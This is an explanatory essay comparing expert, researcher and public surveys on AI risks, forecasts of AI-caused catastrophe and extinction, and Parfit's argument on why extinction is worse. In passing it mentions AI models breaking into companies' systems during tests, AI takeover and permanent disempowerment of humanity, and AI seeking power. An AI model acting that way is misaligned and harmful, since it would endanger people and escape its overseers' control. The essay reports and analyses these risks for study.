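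For the same reason, nobody can add the probabilities together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

The risks are not independent, and one disaster could count under several of them. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures.

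It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. When Slattery (2026) announced the results of *Prioritizing Risks from AI* on an online forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes instead of just AI. He suggested that if they wouldn't, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. The study can't show whether he is right because it has no estimate for a world without AI. Researchers could get one by asking half of a future panel about all cyberattacks and the other half only about those that AI made possible.

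### The researchers' defense of their scale

Saeri and colleagues discuss most of these problems. They mainly argue that comparing deaths with, say, voter suppression always involves difficult judgments, but they still thought it important to account for many kinds of harm. They adapted existing scales instead of inventing their own and tested the result on six experts, who described their thinking aloud as they completed the survey.

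Those tests led the researchers to raise the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because cybercrime alone already costs more than $10 billion every year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. The researchers decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made a long survey harder without making the answers much more precise.

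This is a reasonable defense of a study meant to help regulators decide where to start. A regulator has good reason to act on a 20% chance of either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, says in the MIT Sloan statement that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

The defense is weaker for anyone who wants to know whether extinction is the worst realistic outcome. One extra question, asked only of people who put points on the top level, could have established how many of those points were for the death of most of humanity. The number might have been very small. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting studies in which the probability of reaching 800 million deaths by 2030 was only 0.01–0.35%.

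The researchers propose a separate Delphi study in which experts would first agree on the scale. This would help most with harms such as authoritarian lock-in, which the researchers already doubt should be ranked alongside a million deaths.

### What 4,260 AI researchers worry about most

The Delphi panel consisted of people who specialize in AI's risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much broader group, the people who write AI research papers. The University College London (UCL) team emailed 99,516 of them in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 completed surveys. About three quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and 81% were men.

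O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask researchers for the probability of extinction, because the people who write them have chosen in advance which danger matters. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to at most three. The table shows the most common categories down to existential risk, which came 16th.

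| Greatest worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| The public's misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy; poor performance; regulation; alignment and control | 4.0% each |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality; lack of transparency | 3.8% each |
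| Existential risk | 3.4% |

More researchers worried that people exaggerate what AI can do than worried that AI might end humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and call the result a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks.

The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team divided the answers. "Alignment and control", "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because some answers may have been in more than one category and not every worry about alignment is about extinction. For alignment and control, O'Donovan and colleagues give the example of trusting AI with important decisions without knowing whether it shares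 our interests, which could apply to AI used in a hospital or a bank.

Combined, malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use appeared in nearly 25% of answers, more than twice the highest possible total for losing control of AI. One person who named malicious use said they were not worried about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI". But malicious use could include an engineered pandemic, so these answers don't show that researchers are worried only about small harms.

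The outcome that worries a researcher most may not be the one they consider most severe or most likely. A researcher might think that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and that this would be the worst event in history, yet worry most about losing their job next year. Another might name extinction as their greatest worry while considering it very unlikely. So although the survey is good evidence of what researchers worry about, it is weak evidence of which outcome they think would be worst.

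The researchers' worries were related to what they expected AI to become. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), often understood as AI that can do most things people can, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, and 2% named hype, compared with 10%. So even among researchers who expected AGI, only a small minority put extinction first.

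The survey has two other weaknesses. Only about one in 20 of the people invited completed it, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. It is also dated, because the researchers answered in mid-2024, two years before AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Some who dismissed rogue AI as science fiction might answer differently today, but nobody has repeated the question.

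### How the public's worries compare

O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms that the UK's Office for National Statistics had used in a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three, although the team had expected them to have very different worries. The researchers' fourth choice was less social contact between people, while the public's was worse customer service.

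The groups differed far more about the benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Similarly, less than 1% of researchers did not expect AI to have any positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from many countries, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no major differences between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere.

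Americans have since become more negative about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five US polls that recruited people at random, leaving out less reliable polls that anyone can join. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In June 2026, for example, 52% told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% said the opposite. In 2021, 37% had been more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

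In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, which Roser cites, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the question covered only that danger, so respondents didn't have to weigh it against anything else.

Few people prioritized AI in a poll that did make them choose. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

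This may be because people don't fully believe their own answer, see nothing a politician could do about extinction, or expect it to be so far away that food prices matter more at the next election. The poll suggests that although only 3.4% of researchers put existential risk first, the others may still think it possible.

Worries about privacy and work are more common. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, voters were most negative about AI's effect on privacy, which 63% said AI mostly hurts and 13% said it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Jobs came next, with 56% saying AI mostly hurts them and 21% saying it helps. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and 6% expected an increase.

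People in other countries also worry about AI's effect on work, but they are not necessarily pessimistic about AI overall. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found pessimism about jobs and inequality in a Pew survey of 37 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern overall in a separate 37-country Gallup survey, though worry was high in Western countries.

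### Where the rankings agree

Deliberate misuse is near the top of every list of specific harms from the researchers and the Delphi panel. The panel gave weapons and cyberattacks one of the three highest severity scores and chose them most often as a top concern. Malicious use was the most common worry among the researchers UCL invited, and cybercrime was one of the three harms that they and the British public chose most often. People can already see these harms happening and can easily imagine them getting worse.

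The agreement on false information is more surprising, because false information rarely causes mass killing directly. The panel placed accidental falsehoods among its five most severe risks and two related categories among its top concerns. Misinformation came third when the researchers named harms in their own words, and disinformation was one of the three concerns they shared with the public. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that damage to public debate deserves attention even if it never leads to a collapse.

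Concern about who will gain from AI is also widespread. The Delphi panel described it as power centralization, while the public talks more about jobs. The UCL survey split it among jobs, inequality, concentrated power, profit-seeking and the behavior of technology companies, so each worry looks smaller than the overall concern.

Experts who put cyberattacks or propaganda first may still believe extinction would be far worse. Neither the Delphi panel nor the UCL respondents had to say which outcome would be worst if it happened.

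## How likely experts think extinction is

The surveys that rank AI harms against one another don't include a probability of extinction. Four other studies come closer. A forecasting tournament from 2022 and a large survey of AI researchers from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. The other two, a forecasting panel and a poll of AI safety leaders, are from 2026. Typical answers across the four studies range from less than 0.5% to 25% for this century, but the questions covered different events, and only the tournament had one about extinction alone.

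### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022. The experts included 32 AI specialists, and the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. Participants explained their forecasts in writing and tried to persuade one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, offered prizes for good arguments and accurate forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for forecasts about dates after 2030, it rewarded participants for correctly guessing what the others would predict.

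The extinction question was whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". A separate question covered global catastrophes, with the usual threshold of 10% of humanity. The table shows the median answers that the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar published.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
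| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts thought AI was four times as likely to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 as to cause extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

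### Why months of debate changed few minds

The AI experts' estimate for 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and four months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues say this pattern would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. It makes more sense if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is safer to do when nobody will find out for decades who was right. The most worried participants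 also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Some participants had simpler explanations. In the discussion of the announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Feedback often took more than a week, and by then this person had forgotten most of the reasoning. Teammates mostly appeared under anonymous usernames, and another participant had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. Fatigue and the reliance on comment threads may have kept participants from changing their minds even if they were open to persuasion.

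Timing may also explain part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, would exist by 2070.

| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

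The first row differs from the earlier table because it covers only people who answered the follow-up survey. The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row and little more than twice theirs in the last. So some superforecasters may have doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon more than they doubted that it would be dangerous.

The evidence for this is weak, though. Only 23 AI experts answered the follow-up questions, and those questions weren't limited to extinction caused by AI. The superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% by 2100, so some of the apparent increase could come from the change in wording.

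The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had performed about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Even a clear difference in accuracy on those questions would have told us little about which group is more likely to be right about 2100.

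The participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. These results would support lower estimates if people who are good at guessing others' forecasts are also good at predicting the future. But the superforecasters did better mainly by guessing other superforecasters' answers, which may be because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

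Although their probability estimates differed by a factor of eight, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the main threats to humanity.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed far more people but gave them much less time to think. In October 2023 their organization, AI Impacts, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The 2,778 who replied took about 15 minutes each to answer. The journal version appeared in October 2025, but the answers date from 2023.

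Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace, Stewart and colleagues give the exact differences between the questions in their January 2024 preprint.

| What causes the outcome | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
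| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the median answer to the second question should be no higher than the median for the first, but it was twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Different people answered each version, but AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

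The means are much higher than the medians because some researchers gave very high probabilities. The same answers give a mean risk of about 16% and a median of 5%, so reports of how much risk researchers see depend on which figure they use.

Every respondent also got a question that assumed machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five long-run results, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst result was 5% and the mean was 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good results were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad results at least a 5% chance.

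Newspapers reported the findings as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey question also asked about disempowerment. Grace, the survey's lead researcher, accepts in the *FAQ* on its methods that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Grace adds that the share may be low, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

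The median researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction is therefore at most 5%, and might be much lower.

### Eleven other scenarios

AI Impacts also asked 1,345 of the researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The largest shares chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for these five:

- false information, such as deepfakes (86%);
- large-scale manipulation of public opinion (79%);
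- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%);
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people (73%);
- worsening economic inequality (71%).

None of the eleven scenarios mentioned extinction. The closest was a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose developers had not set its goals correctly, which Grace and colleagues ranked seventh by how much extreme concern it attracted. They also asked the researchers which traits at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have in 2043. Of the eleven traits listed, the researchers considered taking action to gain power the least likely. That trait is central to Carlsmith's argument for extinction.

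This agrees well with the later rankings by the Delphi panel and the UCL respondents, which also placed false information higher than its death toll would suggest. But as with those rankings, it is unclear how far respondents were judging severity and how far likelihood, as Grace and colleagues point out.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. They still seem to be unpublished. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 AI models with human researchers' answers from 2023.

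The models' median was 10%, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than that of the researchers' answers. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they were trained on much of the same human writing.

### Should anyone ask for these probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction, and some of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey had similar complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from a "doomer" perspective, and that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey didn't specify how AI would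 cause extinction.

Others worry about who paid for the survey and who answered it. AI Impacts has received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that often treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored the invitation, suspects that people with less email or stronger opinions were more likely to reply. She also noted that the six venues didn't include the main conferences on AI ethics.

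Grace's reply on bias is detailed and mostly convincing. The invitation vaguely described the topic as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, and even if every missing answer had come from the least worried people, the median would still have been 5%. AI Impacts also found a median of 5% among people who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists can't explain the result.

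With a 15% response rate, the results could be biased in other ways, though that rate is well above the 4% that Grace gives for the UCL survey.

Grace defends asking experts how likely extinction is by arguing that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that regulates AI lightly is assuming that the danger is small, even if no official writes down a number. The survey answers also disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI was worried about it destroying humanity. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't show that the answers are accurate. Grace says the answers should be treated as rough estimates.

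There are strong reasons to doubt the researchers' forecasts. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Some of the researchers' other predictions have already failed. They thought AI would need about 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and it took about three. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites the collection of results OpenAI released in October 2026 and a newspaper headline quoting a mathematician who said the company had "annihilated my field of research". If many researchers gave low probabilities of extinction because they expected slow progress, those probabilities may be too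 low.

The largest known effect of wording lowered estimates. During the tournament project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely extinction from AI was. Some answered with a percentage. Others gave odds in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000). The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower. At that ratio, a 5% risk would become about 1 in 20 million.

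Grace doubts that AI researchers made such a large error, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. An employee of the institute also expects experts and superforecasters to be less easily swayed than the public. Both are probably right that the effect would be smaller for people used to probabilities. But the institute found the effect in the public, and nobody will know how much smaller it is in AI researchers until someone repeats the experiment with them.

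### What a forecasting panel expected in mid-2026

The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked about harms of several sizes.

The smallest was a major harm event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event occurs, both experts and superforecasters see an even chance that it will come by 2035. For the experts, that implies about a 31% chance by then (0.62 × 0.5). Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military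 systems.

The institute asked people how likely a global catastrophe caused directly by AI would be, assuming different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

| Median expert's probability that AI causes a global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
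|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk five times as high by 2050 or 2100. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because society would have less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, though Soares expects governments to waste such warnings.

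If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributes about two thirds of the overall risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Some forecasters found it hard to imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part, so they may have attributed wars or pandemics to AI even when its role was minor.

The panel's forecasts on tyranny are more modest. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes only two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median forecaster expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Forecasters who gave higher numbers argued that AI would make surveillance,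 censorship and repression more effective.

Assuming rapid progress, these experts think two large democracies are much more likely to turn authoritarian by 2040 than AI is to kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. That does not make a permanent tyranny likely, because countries that lose their democracy can regain it. The institute didn't ask how long the change would last or how likely extinction is.

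### The survey of 59 AI safety leaders

The highest of the four results comes from people who work on preventing these disasters. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

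The respondents' comments show that they interpreted the question differently. One put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and mostly had in mind events such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. That answer was valid because the question didn't mention AI, but it means some of the 25% may have little to do with misaligned AI.

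Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted people who work on existential risks to put more resources into preventing AI-enabled takeovers *by humans*, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On misaligned AI, they leaned very slightly toward spending less, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more. The organizers had asked about changes to current spending, so someone could consider misaligned AI the greater danger and still think that takeovers by humans were more neglected. One respondent said they answered mainly according to which issues seemed most neglected.

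One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of beliefs, given them memos by central figures in the same community, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. Some widely read memos had argued for more work on human takeovers, and the poll then found support for that. The same critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another critic thought the group might be missing the strongest critics of the consensus from several schools of thought, including MIRI's and academic machine learning.

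The organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos, and had thought about the subject long before the event, but agreed that an event about existential risk attracts people with a particular outlook. The organizers also warn in their write-up that most respondents had already concluded that the danger deserves their attention. The criticism applies more strongly to the 25% figure than to the priorities, because people who consider extinction very unlikely have little reason to make preventing it their career.

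### How much depends on who answers

This effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey by researchers at Harvard University, who adapted a question from the AI Impacts survey for the audience at a public event about existential risk from AI. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers.

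People who spend an evening hearing about a danger are probably more worried than average, but the difference may have other causes. The Harvard researchers added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later, when AI was much more capable. Nobody knows how much each change contributed, but a tenfold gap on nearly the same question is a reason for caution about any figure from a self-selected group.

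The tournament had a milder form of the same problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the ones who found the subject most important. The experts' 3% estimate is therefore not the view of AI experts in general. This does not make them wrong, since people may join a movement because they find its arguments convincing.

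### Which figures can be compared

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | Who answered | What they gave a probability for | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity in five years | 2100 | 12% |
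| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | The same, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | The same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | within 100 years | 5% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The first two rows are the safest to compare because both groups answered the same question at the same time. The experts' figure is still uncertain, since only 29 experts answered. Grace and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.5–10%, compared with 0.1–0.75% for the superforecasters' figure.

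The third row is reasonably comparable to the two from LEAP. The outcome and deadline are the same, but the forecasts were made four years apart by different experts. The tournament's experts gave 12% without assuming rapid progress, while LEAP's gave 10% even when they did assume it. The later figure would be higher if fear had simply grown along with AI's abilities. One likely reason it is lower is that the tournament attracted more worried experts.

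The last two rows differ in three ways. The safety leaders' estimate includes causes other than AI, they answered after more than two years of fast progress, and they belong to a group selected for its concern. The difference between 5% and 25% therefore can't show that experts have become more worried since 2023.

Comparisons between the other rows mean very little. One person could consistently give a 10% chance that a tenth of humanity dies and a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, because each estimate includes outcomes that the other leaves out. A pandemic that killed a billion people would count only toward the first, and a bloodless takeover only toward the second. The Delphi survey's probabilities are even less comparable, since the catastrophic level that Saeri and colleagues used starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

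Individual estimates can be just as hard to compare. Klainerman notes that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a date in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the same risk at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams could still think extinction is unlikely overall if he expects governments to act.

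The safety leaders' 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the studies contain enough smaller differences to account for this gap. Participants in the tournament gave probabilities four to six times higher for the death of a tenth of humanity than for extinction. Assuming rapid progress raised LEAP's estimates fivefold, and AI experts gave extinction a probability eight times higher than superforecasters did. These factors overlap and come from different studies, so they can't be reliably multiplied together. They do show that two people could hold fairly similar views about AI and still give very different numbers.

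Combining one group's opinions with another's gives only rough figures for extinction alone. If extinction makes up a quarter of the risk of global catastrophe, as the tournament experts' medians suggest, LEAP's 10% implies a 2.5% chance of extinction. If all of the safety leaders' 25% came from AI takeovers, and a takeover would cause extinction about a quarter of the time, as Greenblatt guesses, their figure implies a chance of roughly 6%. The second calculation also assumes that only a takeover could permanently disempower people.

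A better method would be to ask the same people how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and then how likely it is that nobody would survive if it did. Forecasters who agreed on the first question could still disagree on the second, and the organizers could then tell whether the disagreement was about how dangerous AI is or about whether the last few thousand people would survive.

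## How much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors

The experts in the 2022 tournament thought AI was four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone. Whether the smaller disaster deserves more worry depends on how much worse extinction would be. Extinction would kill at most ten times as many people, but many philosophers think a death count leaves out most of the loss.

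The best-known argument comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In a passage from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), reprinted in Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was much greater.

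In a world of eight billion people, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the rest would add only 80 million deaths. But those 80 million people might rebuild, and civilization might then last far longer than it has so far. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ human lives, more than a million times the number alive today. Parfit's argument therefore depends on the survivors recovering. If they never did, the two wars would be about equally bad in the long run.

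### Do most people agree with Parfit?

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked 257 members of the British public to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more believable. Of the 213 people who ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best, only 23% thought the greater difference was between the 80% catastrophe and extinction.

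Other participants read altered versions. Some read about zebras instead of people, and others about a catastrophe that sterilized people without killing anyone. The researchers reminded another group that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from extinction. A final group read that unless everyone died, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows how many agreed with Parfit in each case.

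| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. They suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought carefully. In line with this, participants who did better on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers were somewhat more likely to agree. But about half of the British group and most of the American group still disagreed after the reminder, so forgetting about the future can't be the whole explanation.

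Agreement was strongest in the version with the wonderful future, but that version left out any doubt about whether the future will be good. The researchers recruited the small group of people focused on existential risk partly through an effective altruism newsletter, so many of them had probably seen Parfit's argument before.

### When expected deaths are equal

Extending the earlier example of an AI-assisted attack shows why the disagreement matters. All the probabilities here are invented.

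| Outcome | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 20% | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Global catastrophe | 1% | 800 million | 8 million |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |

Both of the larger disasters rank far above the attack, but they tie on expected deaths. They differ once future people are counted. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. The global catastrophe would match that only if it had a one in ten chance of permanently preventing recovery (0.01 × 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹³).

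Irreversibility can also be a reason to rank extinction as worse than a catastrophe with survivors, even for someone who doesn't count each missing future life as a loss. After 800 million deaths, more than seven billion people could mourn the dead, repair the damage and try to prevent the next disaster. Extinction would end every language, family and unfinished piece of work. But irreversibility doesn't make extinction worse than a permanent tyranny, which also can't be undone.

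Few people seem to rank risks by this kind of calculation. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30%, which amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths. Respondents' median estimate of the actual probability was 5%. In a separate survey, Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

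In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered their threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare and other issues than the other participants did. A short course in expected-value reasoning didn't change people's priorities either. People may doubt that a government can do much about extinction, though most agree that it could do something.

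### If only people who will exist anyway count

Some philosophers deny that unborn people lose anything by never existing. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years and give up the ability to have children, so human history ends when they die. The principle that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone implies that nothing bad has happened.

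Someone who accepts this principle would still think it terrible for an AI to kill eight billion people. But they would disagree with Parfit about the two nuclear wars, because they would think killing the last 1% adds only about 1% to the loss. They also couldn't use future lives to break the tie in the invented example.

Parfit replies with the example of a woman he calls Clare. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a life well worth living but die of a disease at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. Yet conceiving now would not be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist. So one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for no one.

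This is a strong objection to the principle, but it doesn't show that extinction is a million times worse than a catastrophe with survivors. Clare will have one child either way, while extinction changes how many people ever live. Parfit agrees that cases that change the number of people raise the hardest questions. Ordinary people are unsure about them too. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better").

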